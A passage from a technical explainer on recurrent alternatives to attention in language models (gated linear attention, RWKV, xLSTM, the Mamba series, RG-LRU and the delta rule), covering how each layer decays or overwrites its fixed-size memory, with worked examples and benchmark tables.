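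Version 6 (Finch) makes the decay depend on the text. The layer computes a vector $d_t$ from a mix of the current and previous tokens, and the decay factors are $w_t = \exp(-\exp(d_t))$, which lie between 0 and 1. To save parameters, the layer forms $d_t$ by adding a correction to a learned vector, and the correction passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers. The proportions in which token shift mixes the two tokens also depend on the text.

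### Gated Linear Attention: a gate for each token and key channel

Yang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same update from the side of linear attention. In Gated Linear Attention (GLA), the state changes by

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t) + v_t k_t^\top$$

where $a_t$ contains one factor for each key channel, computed from the current token. Written out over all earlier tokens, the output is

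$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i \sum_{c} q_{t,c}\, k_{i,c} \prod_{j=i+1}^{t} a_{j,c}$$

with $c$ running over the key channels. The gates don't distort the stored values. They change how much each channel counts when the layer matches a query to a key, and the change depends on every token in between.

In principle, each entry of the state could have its own gate. For one head with 256-dimensional keys and 512-dimensional values in a model 2,048 channels wide, mapping the token directly to these gates would take 268 million parameters. GLA computes the gates for all four heads of such a layer with about 49,000 parameters, because it uses only one gate per key channel and first reduces the token's vector to 16 numbers. Yang and colleagues also tried adding gates for the value channels, but this helped very little.

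#### Clearing the memory at a document boundary

The benefit of a computed gate is clearest where one document ends and an unrelated one begins. Developers often join documents into one long training sequence, with a marker between them. The layer should drop most of what it holds at the marker but keep most of it within a document, and a fixed factor can't do both. One hundred tokens into the new document, a RetNet head with a half-life of 22 tokens has reduced the end of the old document to 4% of its original strength, and the beginning of the new one to almost the same level. A head with a half-life of 2,839 tokens still retains about 98% of both.

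If a layer sets its factor to 0.999 at ordinary tokens and 0.01 at the marker, then after the same hundred tokens the old document retains less than 1% of its strength, while the start of the new one retains 90%. With separate gates for each key channel, the layer can also clear some channels and keep others, which could hold information that often stays the same from one document to the next, such as the language.

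How abruptly a layer can forget depends on the formula for its gate. In RWKV-6, $d_t = -7$ gives a half-life of about 760 tokens, and $d_t = 2$ wipes out all but 0.06% of a channel in a single step. GLA is more sluggish by design. It takes the 16th root of a sigmoid,

$$a_t = \sigma(x_t W_1 W_2 + b)^{1/16}$$

where $x_t$ is the token's vector and $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are learned. A sigmoid of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.958 and a half-life of exactly 16 tokens. Even a sigmoid of 0.01 leaves 75% of the old content in place, so the layer would need 16 such tokens in a row to get down to 1%. To do it in one step, the number going into the sigmoid would have to be about −74. GLA can thus forget quickly over a sentence, but a clean break at a single marker is hard for it.

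These gates also use less information than those of an LSTM, which depend on the network's previous output as well as the new token. GLA and RWKV-6 omit the previous output so that a chip can compute the gates for a whole training text at once. How much a layer forgets therefore doesn't depend on what its state contains. In all but the lowest layers, the token's vector already carries information about the text before it, which partly makes up for the omission.

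#### How much the gates improve a model

Yang and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models on 7 billion tokens each and varied only the decay. The last column shows their training perplexities converted to loss.

| Decay | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.21 | 3.14 |
| One fixed factor per head, as in RetNet | 16.55 | 2.81 |
| One factor per head, computed from the token | 15.56 | 2.74 |
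| One factor per key channel, computed from the token (GLA) | 14.77 | 2.69 |

About three quarters of the improvement comes from having any decay. Using one gate per key channel adds less, but still helps more than enlarging the state. A version of GLA with half the state reached 15.29, and one with four times the state reached 14.61. The test didn't include a fixed decay factor per channel, which RWKV-5 uses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separate channels.

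Decay matters far more here than in RetNet's own experiment, where removing it raised perplexity by only 7%. Word order may explain the difference. A plain sum of key-value products is the same regardless of token order, but decay makes it depend on order by giving older tokens less weight. RetNet also rotates its queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so token order still affects its output without decay. GLA has no such rotation and relies on its gates to encode order.

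At a larger scale, the advantage of computed gates over fixed ones is less certain. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Yang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 17.22 for GLA and 18.64 for RetNet on Wikipedia text. When Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) retrained both designs at the same size and on the same number of tokens for *HGRN2*, RetNet was slightly ahead, at 17.3 against 17.6. At 2.7 billion parameters, GLA led, with 15.5 against 15.8. Differences in training settings may explain the disagreement between the two comparisons.

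The gates made a clearer difference when the model had to find particular facts in a document. On two information-extraction tests, Yang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter GLA scored 19.9 and 50.6, while RetNet scored 14.3 and 42.8. The transformer scored well above both, at 27.4 and 66.6.

Both kinds of decay help models handle long texts. Plain linear attention broke down when Schlag and colleagues carried its state from one segment to the next. GLA and RetNet models trained on 2,048-token texts kept working on texts of up to about 18,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues trained another GLA model on 24,000-token texts by passing the state through twelve segments. This model did about as well as one trained directly on 8,000-token texts.

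### HGRN2, Lightning Attention and xLSTM

Several other designs use the same update with different rules for the factors. HGRN2 has the recurrence of GLA but no separate key. It uses one minus the forget gate $f_t$ instead:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(f_t) + v_t (1-f_t)^\top$$

In HGRN2, a channel that keeps 99% of its old content can write new content at only 1% strength, as in a running average. HGRN2 also sets a lower limit on each gate, which is zero in the bottom layer and rises with depth. Upper layers therefore have to retain content for longer, while lower layers can focus on nearby words. RWKV-4 developed a similar pattern through its starting values and training. In a comparison of models with 1.3 billion parameters, HGRN2 reached a perplexity of 16.9, better than GLA and RetNet, although it has less control over what it stores.

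Lightning Attention goes back to a fixed factor per head but computes the update in a new way. Adding up the state token by token is slow on a GPU, so Qin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Various Lengths, Constant Speed*, split the text into blocks. Within a block, the layer compares queries and keys directly, as ordinary attention does. For everything before the block, it reads the state, which it then updates once for the whole block. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, so training speed in tokens per second stays constant as texts get longer.

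The xLSTM reaches the same kind of memory from the LSTM. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, replaced the LSTM's single memory numbers with a matrix in a layer type they call mLSTM. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives its equations, here with $S_t$ for the matrix:

$$S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + i_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t k_t, \qquad \tilde h_t = \frac{S_t q_t}{\max(|n_t \cdot q_t|,\, 1)}$$

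The forget gate $f_t$ is one number per head, computed from the token. The input gate $i_t$ is an exponential with no upper limit, which gives the layer another way to forget. Suppose the layer has stored 100 tokens with $i = 1$, and the next token has $i = e^7$, about 1,100. If all the keys match the query equally well, the new token gets 92% of the weight after normalisation, even though the layer has erased nothing. Beck and colleagues introduced this gate because the old LSTM was poor at replacing a stored value when a better one arrived.

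### The designs in 2025 and 2026

Few of these layers are still used in their original form, but newer layers use their ways of forgetting. In 2024, gated retention replaced RetNet's fixed factor with one computed per head from each token. *A Survey of Retentive Network* (2025) describes gated retention as part of a later language model design. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, has the same kind of gate. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate factor for each key channel, as GLA does. MiniMax, a Chinese company, built large models on Lightning Attention in 2025 and then returned to full attention. The xLSTM is still studied under its own name, with new scaling experiments on its matrix memory in 2025.

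According to *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025), a separate decay factor for each channel is harder to compute efficiently than a single shared factor but clearly improves the loss. RWKV-7, the current version, keeps the separate factors, adds the delta rule, and returns to the simpler token shift of versions 4 and 5. Its decay factors can't fall below about 0.55, so decay alone removes at most about 45% of a channel's content per token.

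The table compares the original designs for a layer 2,048 channels wide. State sizes are based on heads of 128 channels for Lightning Attention and a single head for mLSTM; more heads would make mLSTM's state smaller. The third column gives the number of tokens at which a KV cache without shared heads becomes as large as the state.

| Design | Numbers in the state, per layer | Equivalent KV cache | Decay factors | Does the input control them? |
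|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 1,048,576 | 256 tokens | One per head, set by formula | No |
| Lightning Attention | 262,144 | 64 tokens | One per head | No |
| RWKV-4 | 10,240 | 2.5 tokens | One per channel, learned | No |
| RWKV-5 | 135,168 | 33 tokens | One per key channel, learned | No |
| RWKV-6 | 135,168 | 33 tokens | One per key channel | Yes |
| GLA | 524,288 | 128 tokens | One per key channel | Yes |
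| HGRN2 | 262,144 | 64 tokens | One per key channel, with a lower limit that rises with depth | Yes |
| xLSTM (mLSTM) | 4,196,352 | 1,025 tokens | One per head | Yes |

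## How do Mamba and RG-LRU keep a fixed-size memory?

Mamba comes from the state-space models of control theory, a separate tradition from linear attention, but its second version turned out to be linear attention with decay. RG-LRU, the recurrent layer in Google DeepMind's Hawk and Griffin models, is closer to the LSTM and stores its memory as a vector instead of the matrix used by the others.

### S4: the same dynamics for every token

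A state-space model describes a system whose hidden state changes continuously over time. For a single input signal $x(t)$, it has the form

$$h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C^\top h(t)$$

The state $h(t)$ consists of $N$ numbers, and $y(t)$ is the output. The matrix $A$ determines how the state changes on its own, the vector $B$ determines how the input enters the state, and the vector $C$ determines how the state produces the output.

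Text arrives in separate tokens, so the system needs discretising: the model treats the tokens as samples of a continuous signal, a step $\Delta$ apart, and calculates how far the state moves between two samples. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, used the bilinear rule for this in their model S4:

$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B x_t, \qquad \bar A = \big(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\big)^{-1}\big(I + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\big), \qquad \bar B = \big(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\big)^{-1}\Delta B$$

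In the simplest case, the state is a single number, with $A = -1$ and $B = 1$. A step of 0.1 gives $\bar A = 0.905$ and $\bar B = 0.095$. The state is then a running average of the inputs with a half-life of about seven tokens, or half that if the step is doubled.

S4 uses a larger state and a starting matrix, called HiPPO, that lets the state hold a compressed history of the input. In an earlier state-space model, replacing a random matrix with HiPPO raised accuracy at classifying handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, from 60% to 98%. S4 greatly reduced the computation that such matrices require. It reached 88% accuracy on Path-X, a test with sequences of about 16,000 steps on which all earlier models had done no better than guessing. On Wikipedia text, it came within 0.8 perplexity of a transformer.

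Because $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ are the same at every step, the output is a weighted sum with fixed weights:

$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} \big(C^\top \bar A^{\,j} \bar B\big)\, x_{t-j}$$

This is a convolution, which a chip can compute for a whole training text at once. S4 switches back to the step-by-step form for decoding.

The formula's weakness is that an input from 50 tokens ago gets the same weight whether it was a name or a comma. An earlier layer can shrink the vectors of unimportant tokens, but each of those tokens still decays the memory by one step. RetNet also has fixed decay, but its keys and queries depend on the token. In S4, the counterparts of keys and queries, $B$ and $C$, are fixed too.

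*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) tested this with a task called selective copying. A small model reads 4,096 tokens and has to reproduce 16 of them, which are scattered at irregular intervals among noise tokens. With S4 layers, the model scored 18.3%. Adding gates around the S4 layer raised the score to about 57%. Making the layer's dynamics depend on the token instead raised it to 97% without gates.

### Mamba: a step size for every token

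Mamba computes the step size and both maps from the current token. A layer has many channels, each with $N$ numbers of state, which together form a matrix with one row per channel:

$$S_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\odot S_{t-1} + (\Delta_t \odot x_t)\,B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t C_t$$

Here $x_t$ and $\Delta_t$ have one entry per channel, and $B_t$ and $C_t$ have $N$ entries each, shared by all channels. The decay factor for channel $c$ and column $n$ is $\exp(\Delta_{t,c}A_{c,n})$, where $A_{c,n}$ is a learned negative number that stays the same for all tokens. (Gu and Dao's paper gives a slightly different factor for the input, but as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out, the released code uses plain $\Delta_t$.)

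Every entry of the state has its own decay factor. Gated Linear Attention avoided this because computing so many gates directly would take too many parameters. Mamba avoids that problem by computing only one step size per channel from the token. The entries in a row decay at different rates, but they all speed up or slow down together. At the start of training, the rates in each row run from 1 to 16 and the basic step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, which gives half-lives between 0.4 and 693 tokens.

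#### Large and small steps

The effect of the step size is easiest to see with one number of state per channel, $A=-1$ and $B=1$. Mamba computes the step as $\Delta_t = \ln(1+e^{z_t})$, where $z_t$ is a learned linear function of the token. The decay factor is then $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1/(1+e^{z_t}) = 1-\sigma(z_t)$. With the paper's factor for the input, the update becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

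This is an ordinary gate, like those used in recurrent networks since the LSTM. If $z_t = 5$, the step is large, and the channel keeps only 0.7% of its old content and replaces the rest with input from the new token. If $z_t = -10$, the step is tiny, and the channel still keeps 96% of its content after a thousand such tokens. A Mamba layer can therefore clear its memory at a single document marker, which is hard for Gated Linear Attention, and can pass over filler words while losing almost nothing it has stored.

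The step size controls both forgetting and writing, so a token that clears a channel also writes to it strongly. The layer can still use $B_t$ to keep a token out of the state when the step is large.

Gu and Dao measured the contribution of each part in models of about 350 million parameters.

| What depends on the token | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.93 |
| Only $B_t$ | 10.15 |
| Only $C_t$ | 9.98 |
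| Only the step size $\Delta_t$ | 9.81 |
| All three | 8.71 |

Making the step size depend on the token helps most on its own, but a larger state is useful mainly when $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the token. When they did, increasing $N$ from 1 to 16 lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71, for about 1% more parameters. When they were fixed, the same increase lowered perplexity by only 0.07.

Token-dependent dynamics are a disadvantage for some kinds of data. When Gu and Dao replaced S4 layers with selective ones, their model became worse at predicting long recordings of piano music. A sound wave is a continuous signal sampled at regular intervals, and fixed dynamics suit such signals well.

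#### The memory of the 2.8-billion-parameter model

The largest original Mamba model has 2.8 billion parameters. The configuration file of a fine-tuned version, xiuyul's *mamba-2.8b-zephyr*, lists 64 layers, a width of 2,560 and no changes to the default state settings. By default, each layer doubles the width internally and keeps 16 numbers per channel:

$$64 \times (2 \times 2{,}560) \times 16 = 5{,}242{,}880 \text{ numbers}$$

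In 16-bit numbers, this memory takes up 10 MiB, whatever the length of the text. The KV cache of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reaches that size after 80 tokens. The 10 MiB excludes the recent inputs stored for a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it.

After training on 300 billion tokens, this model averaged 63.3% on common-sense and word-prediction tests. Pythia, a family of open transformers trained on the same data, scored 59.1% at the same size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the lead may come from Mamba's newer training recipe. In experiments up to 1.3 billion parameters, Gu and Dao found that Mamba matched a transformer with an equally modern recipe. They also measured Mamba's generation throughput at four to five times that of a similar-sized transformer, mainly because the small state leaves room for larger batches.

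### Mamba-2: linear attention with one decay factor per head

Changing dynamics rule out S4's convolution, so Mamba trains with a parallel scan, which combines many steps of a recurrence at once. The scan makes no use of the matrix-multiplication units that provide most of a modern chip's speed. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, solved this by giving up most of the decay factors. In Mamba-2, the channels form heads of 64 or 128, and each head has a single decay factor per token, $a_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$, where $A$ is now one negative number. The update for a head is

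$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, x_t B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t C_t$$

Each term has a counterpart in linear attention:

| Mamba-2 | Linear attention with decay |
|---|---|
| $x_t$, the head's input | value $v_t$ |
| $B_t$, the map into the state | key $k_t$ |
| $C_t$, the map out of the state | query $q_t$ |
| $a_t$, the decay factor | decay factor, one per head |
| $\Delta_t$, the step size | strength of writing |

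With these names, the update is $S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t v_t k_t^\top$ and the output is $S_t q_t$. If $a_t$ and $\Delta_t$ are always 1, this is plain linear attention. If $a_t$ is instead a constant below 1, it is RetNet's update without the rotations. The update also has the form of xLSTM's matrix memory without the normaliser, except that in Mamba-2 the step size sets both the forget gate and the input gate. Unlike in ordinary attention, Mamba's heads share their keys and queries and differ only in their values and decay.

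This equivalence is narrower than the title of Dao and Gu's paper implies. As they note, it covers linear attention and its relatives, but not softmax attention, whose exact state would be infinitely large.

#### What the restriction buys

Written out over all earlier tokens, the output of one channel $c$ in the first Mamba is

$$y_{t,c} = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big[\sum_{n} C_{t,n}B_{i,n}\,\exp\!\Big(A_{c,n}\!\!\sum_{j=i+1}^{t}\!\Delta_{j,c}\Big)\Big]\,\Delta_{i,c}\,x_{i,c}$$

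The expression in square brackets is the weight of token $i$ at token $t$. It differs from channel to channel, so a layer with 5,120 channels has 5,120 separate tables of weights. In Mamba-2, the decay no longer depends on $n$ and moves out of the inner sum:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \big(a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{i+1}\big)\,(C_t\cdot B_i)\,\Delta_i\,x_i$$

All channels of a head now share one table of weights. A chip can compute this table by multiplying a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys, as in a transformer, and then scaling the entries by the decay.

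Dao and Gu's implementation was two to eight times faster than Mamba's scan and allowed states eight times as large with little slowdown. At the dimensions of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a state that large would hold about 42 million numbers, as many as Llama's cache after 640 tokens. In training, the new layer became faster than optimised softmax attention at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000.

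Mamba-2's larger state has to make up for coarser forgetting. In the Gated Linear Attention tests, one forgetting factor per head did somewhat worse than one per key channel. Dao and Gu found Mamba-2 better than Mamba for the same training compute, and a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 beat the original 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. But Lahoti and colleagues, including Dao and Gu, judge Mamba-2 weaker than Mamba when both use the same resources for decoding, so the restriction to one factor per head mainly helped training.

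### Mamba-3: changes aimed at decoding

Lahoti and colleagues kept Mamba-2's single decay factor and made three changes to the update.

#### A new discretisation

To discretise a state-space model, one has to estimate how much input flows in between two tokens. Mamba and Mamba-2 use only the value at the end of the interval. Mamba-3 takes a weighted average of both ends, with a weight $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 that it computes from the token:

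$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\, a_t\, v_{t-1}k_{t-1}^\top + \lambda_t\,\Delta_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

With $\lambda_t = 1$, this is Mamba-2. Otherwise, the layer writes part of each pair immediately and the rest one token later. This mixing of neighbouring tokens can replace the short convolution in earlier Mamba layers, provided the keys and queries also get learned constant offsets. In a 440-million-parameter model, the new rule alone lowered perplexity from 16.68 to 16.49, and adding the offsets lowered it to 15.72. Putting the short convolution back raised it slightly, to 15.85.

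The rule's benefit probably has little to do with more accurate integration. *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules* (Chang, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) shows that if decay and step size are constant, $\lambda$ affects only the weight of the current token. A token $m$ steps back has weight $\Delta a^m$ regardless of $\lambda$. Some heads in the early layers have memories shorter than two tokens and mostly pass on the previous token, so they learn a small $\lambda$ to keep the current token out of their output.

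This explains why fixing $\lambda$ at 1/2 before training barely raises perplexity (from 15.72 to 15.76), while resetting it to 1/2 in a single early layer of a trained model lowers accuracy on a word-prediction test by 9 to 20 points. Models trained with the fixed value learn to exclude the current token by making its key and query nearly orthogonal. A trained model that relied on a small $\lambda$ has not learned to do this. Token shift in RWKV also serves to pass on the previous token, although the two designs were derived very differently.

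#### Complex-valued states

The decay factors in Mamba and Mamba-2 are positive, so they can shrink the state but never flip its sign or rotate it. This makes it hard for these models to track anything that alternates. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A model that can rotate its state can easily compute parity by starting at (1, 0) and turning the state 180 degrees at every 1. After the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the state has turned three times and is at (−1, 0), which means the number of ones is odd.

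Complex numbers describe such rotations. S4 used complex states, but Mamba switched to real ones, which Gu and Dao found gave a lower perplexity on text (8.71 compared with 9.16). Mamba-3 brings back the effect of complex states without storing complex numbers, by rotating keys and queries by angles that add up from token to token. Many transformers encode position with a similar rotation, but their angles depend only on position, whereas Mamba-3 computes its angles from the text.

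On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity, but only 1.6 when its rotations were replaced with ordinary position-based ones. Mamba-2 scored 0.9. On arithmetic with brackets, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, Mamba-3 scored 87.8, compared with 93.5 for a version of Gated DeltaNet that allows negative factors. However, *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, at finite precision, a single layer with Mamba-3's kind of rotation can track only changes whose order doesn't matter. That includes counting ones but not following a deck of cards as it is shuffled.

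#### Several inputs and outputs per step

The third change uses arithmetic units that otherwise stand idle. When Mamba decodes a token, it performs about 2.5 operations per byte it moves, less than 1% of what an H100 could do in that time. Nearly all of the traffic comes from reading and writing the state. Mamba-3's multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) version therefore does more with the state while it is on the chip. It writes four key-value pairs per token instead of one and reads the state with four queries:

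$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t \sum_{r=1}^{4} v_t^{(r)} k_t^{(r)\top}$$

The formula leaves out the rotation and the second input term. The state stays the same size. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) had already replaced S4's many single-input systems with one multi-input system, but that system's dynamics were fixed.

In a test with 128 sequences on an H100, one decoding step of a Mamba-3 layer took 0.179 ms with MIMO and 0.156 ms without. Mamba-2 took 0.203 ms, but some of that difference comes from software, because Lahoti and colleagues wrote new decoding code for Mamba-3 and used the released code for Mamba-2. MIMO's extra arithmetic slows the layer when it processes many tokens together. Reading a 16,384-token prompt took a fifth longer, and the training code ran at half the speed.

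The table compares models with 1.5 billion parameters after training on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns show scores on tests where the model must retrieve facts from a document.

| Model | Perplexity | Average on seven language tests | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
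| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 10.24 | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |

Without MIMO, Mamba-3's lead over Gated DeltaNet is small, between 0.1 and 0.7 points at the four sizes tested. With MIMO, the lead grows from 0.3 points in the smallest model to 1.8 in the largest. In another test, the MIMO version matched Mamba-2's perplexity with half the state size. On the document tests, only the MIMO version improved on Mamba-2, and the transformer, last in the first two columns, was far ahead of all the recurrent models. Lahoti and colleagues expect such layers to be used mainly alongside attention.

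### RG-LRU: a vector as memory

De, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Griffin*, took a simpler route. Their real-gated linear recurrent unit, or RG-LRU, keeps one number per channel and has neither keys nor queries. It computes two gates from its input $x_t$:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_a x_t + b_a), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + b_x)$$

The recurrence gate $r_t$ controls the decay, and the input gate $i_t$ scales the new input. For one channel, with every symbol a single number:

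$$a_t = a^{\,8 r_t}, \qquad h_t = \sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;\, i_t\, x_t + a_t\, h_{t-1}$$

Each channel has its own learned number $a$ between 0 and 1. When $r_t$ is close to 0, $a_t$ is close to 1 and the square root is close to 0, so the channel keeps its content and ignores the token. When $r_t$ is close to 1, the channel forgets at its fastest rate, $a^8$. At the start of training, $a^8$ lies between 0.9 and 0.999, which corresponds to half-lives of 7 to 693 tokens. Mamba's gate can either pause a channel's forgetting or clear the channel in one step. The RG-LRU gate can also pause forgetting at any time, but it can't clear a channel in one step unless training makes that channel's $a$ small.

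The square root keeps the magnitude of the state steady. If the old state and the scaled input are independent and both have variance 1, the new state has variance $a_t^2 + (1-a_t^2) = 1$, whatever the decay. A channel that decays slowly can therefore still take in new content at a useful strength. At a decay factor of 0.99, new input is scaled by 0.14, compared with 0.01 in a running average such as HGRN2's.

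This memory is very small. The table gives sizes for models 2,048 channels wide, in which Mamba's layers expand to 4,096 channels and RG-LRU's to about 2,730. The third column gives the number of tokens at which a KV cache without shared heads reaches the same size.

| Layer | Numbers in the state | Equivalent KV cache | Decay factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG-LRU | about 2,730 | less than 1 token | One per channel |
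| Mamba, $N=16$ | 65,536 | 16 tokens | One per entry |
| Mamba-2 or Mamba-3, $N=128$ | 524,288 | 128 tokens | One per head |

RG-LRU applies a short convolution over four tokens before the recurrence. The convolution stores the three previous inputs, so it needs three times as much memory as the recurrence itself. Like RWKV-4, RG-LRU has a vector state, which gives it no way to look up one item among many.

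### Hawk and Griffin

De and colleagues built two models with this layer. Hawk uses only RG-LRU to move information between tokens. Griffin follows every two recurrent layers with one layer of sliding-window attention over 1,024 tokens. The attention layers have exact access to recent tokens, and the recurrent layers carry information over longer distances. Griffin's memory is still limited in size, but most of it is in the attention window. With one 128-dimensional KV head, an attention layer stores up to 262,144 numbers, nearly a hundred times as many as the RG-LRU layer in the table.

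Griffin reached a lower loss than a comparable transformer at every compute budget, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hawk's loss was slightly higher than the transformer's, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The training sequences were 2,048 tokens long, and Griffin's attention window covered half that length, so these runs required little long-range memory.

After training on 300 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter Hawk averaged 63.8% on six standard tests, and Griffin 65.8%. A 6-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same data averaged 64.2%. At 3 billion parameters, Hawk averaged 59.5%, ahead of Mamba's 58.5%, with half as many training tokens. The 14-billion-parameter Griffin matched Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 (69.5% and 69.3%) with about a seventh as many training tokens, though the training data was different. Despite the similar averages, Griffin did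 worse on knowledge, scoring 49.5% on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, compared with Llama 2's 54.8%.

Griffin handled texts longer than its training sequences better than transformers did. It also efficiently learned to copy text and retrieve exact details when De and colleagues trained it on those tasks. Without such training, both Hawk and Griffin did worse than transformers on both tasks. Google later released open models based on Griffin, called RecurrentGemma.

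## How does the delta rule overwrite what is already stored?

The delta rule can replace one outdated value and leave the others alone, whereas decay weakens a whole head or channel at once. Before a layer writes a value under a key, it reads what the state already returns for that key, then writes only the correction. *kda mathematics* explains that the rule began as a way to train early neural networks, where it was known as the Widrow-Hoff rule. Schlag and colleagues brought it to linear attention in 2021.

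### Writing twice under one key

Suppose a program sets a variable to one value and later to another. A model reading the program should then use only the second. In the state below, the key (1, 0) returns the variable's old value, (4, 2), and the key (0, 1) returns an unrelated value, (3, 1):

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The variable's new value is (1, 5). Plain linear attention adds it to the first column, so the key (1, 0) now returns (5, 7), the sum of the old and new values. If the layer first decays the state by half, the key returns (3, 6), and the unrelated value shrinks to (1.5, 0.5). A decay factor of zero would erase the old value, but it would also erase everything else in the state.

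Separate decay factors for each key channel would help here, because the key (1, 0) uses only the first channel. They don't help with a key such as (0.6, 0.8), which uses both, because the layer would have to clear both channels to remove what the state stores under that key.

The delta rule changes the update to

$$S_t = S_{t-1} - b_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Here $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value the state currently returns for the key, and $b_t$ is a writing strength between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. In the example, with $b_t = 1$, the layer reads (4, 2), subtracts the new value (1, 5) and gets an error of (3, −3). It then removes this error from the state:

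$$S = \begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}3\\-3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now returns exactly (1, 5), and the unrelated key still returns (3, 1). With $b_t = 0.5$, the first key would return (2.5, 3.5), halfway between the old value and the new one.

Overlapping keys still interfere with each other under the delta rule. In the earlier example, the layer stored (4, 2) under (1, 0) and then (1, 5) under (0.6, 0.8). With the delta rule, the newer key returns exactly (1, 5), whereas plain linear attention returned (3.4, 6.2). But the correction also changes what the older key returns, from (4, 2) to (3.16, 4.28). If the text keeps repeating the two pairs in turn, each round shrinks the remaining error to 36% of its previous size, so the outputs for both keys converge to the correct values. Under plain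 addition, repetition makes the errors larger.

The additional read takes little computation. For a head with 128-dimensional keys and values, it raises the number of multiplications per token from 32,768 to 49,152, regardless of text length. Training was the harder problem, because each correction depends on the state left by the previous one. The layer, which became known as DeltaNet, therefore attracted little attention until 2024, when Songlin Yang and others found a way to compute the corrections for a whole block of tokens together.

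### One step of gradient descent

The update is also a small piece of learning. Take the state as the weights of a tiny model that should return $v_t$ when it receives $k_t$, and measure its error by

$$L(S) = \tfrac12\,\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$$

The gradient of this loss is $(S k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$, so one step of gradient descent with step size $b_t$ is exactly the delta rule. In the example above, one step lowers the loss from 9 to 2.25 if $b_t = 0.5$, or to zero if $b_t = 1$. This learning happens while the model reads, and it changes only the fast weights (the state).

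The same calculation shows why these layers scale their keys to length one. A step multiplies the error by $1 - b_t\,(k_t\cdot k_t)$. If a key has length 2 and $b_t$ is 1, this factor is −3, so the update triples the error instead of removing it.

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, use this reading to sort recurrent layers by the loss they reduce:

| Loss | Layer |
|---|---|
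| $-(S k_t)\cdot v_t$ | Linear attention |
| $\tfrac12\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$ | DeltaNet |
| $\tfrac12\lVert f_S(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2$, where $f_S$ is a nonlinear function with weights $S$ | Test-time training layers, Titans |
| $\tfrac12\sum_{i\le t}\lVert S k_i - v_i\rVert^2$ | Mesa layer |

The loss for linear attention has no minimum and keeps falling as the state grows, so the layer adds the same pair again even if the state already returns the right value. Decaying the state corresponds to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

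Test-time training layers and Google's Titans replace the matrix with a more flexible function, such as a small neural network, whose weights serve as the state. This function can represent relations between keys and values that no single matrix can. But its updates are nonlinear, so a chip can't combine many of them into a few matrix multiplications. As Yang and colleagues note, both designs therefore update the memory only after a whole block of tokens. Within a block, they measure each token's error against an outdated state. The Mesa layer keeps the matrix but fits it to all earlier key-value pairs instead of only the latest.

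Longhorn uses DeltaNet's loss, but instead of taking a gradient step, it solves for the state that best balances staying close to the old state with fitting the new key-value pair. This gives the delta rule with strength $b_t/(1 + b_t\,k_t\cdot k_t)$, which can't overshoot however long the key is.

### From DeltaNet to Gated DeltaNet

DeltaNet corrects one key at a time. At a document boundary, where hundreds of stored pairs become useless at once, it has no quick way to clear them. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) decays the state by one factor per head before it applies the delta rule:

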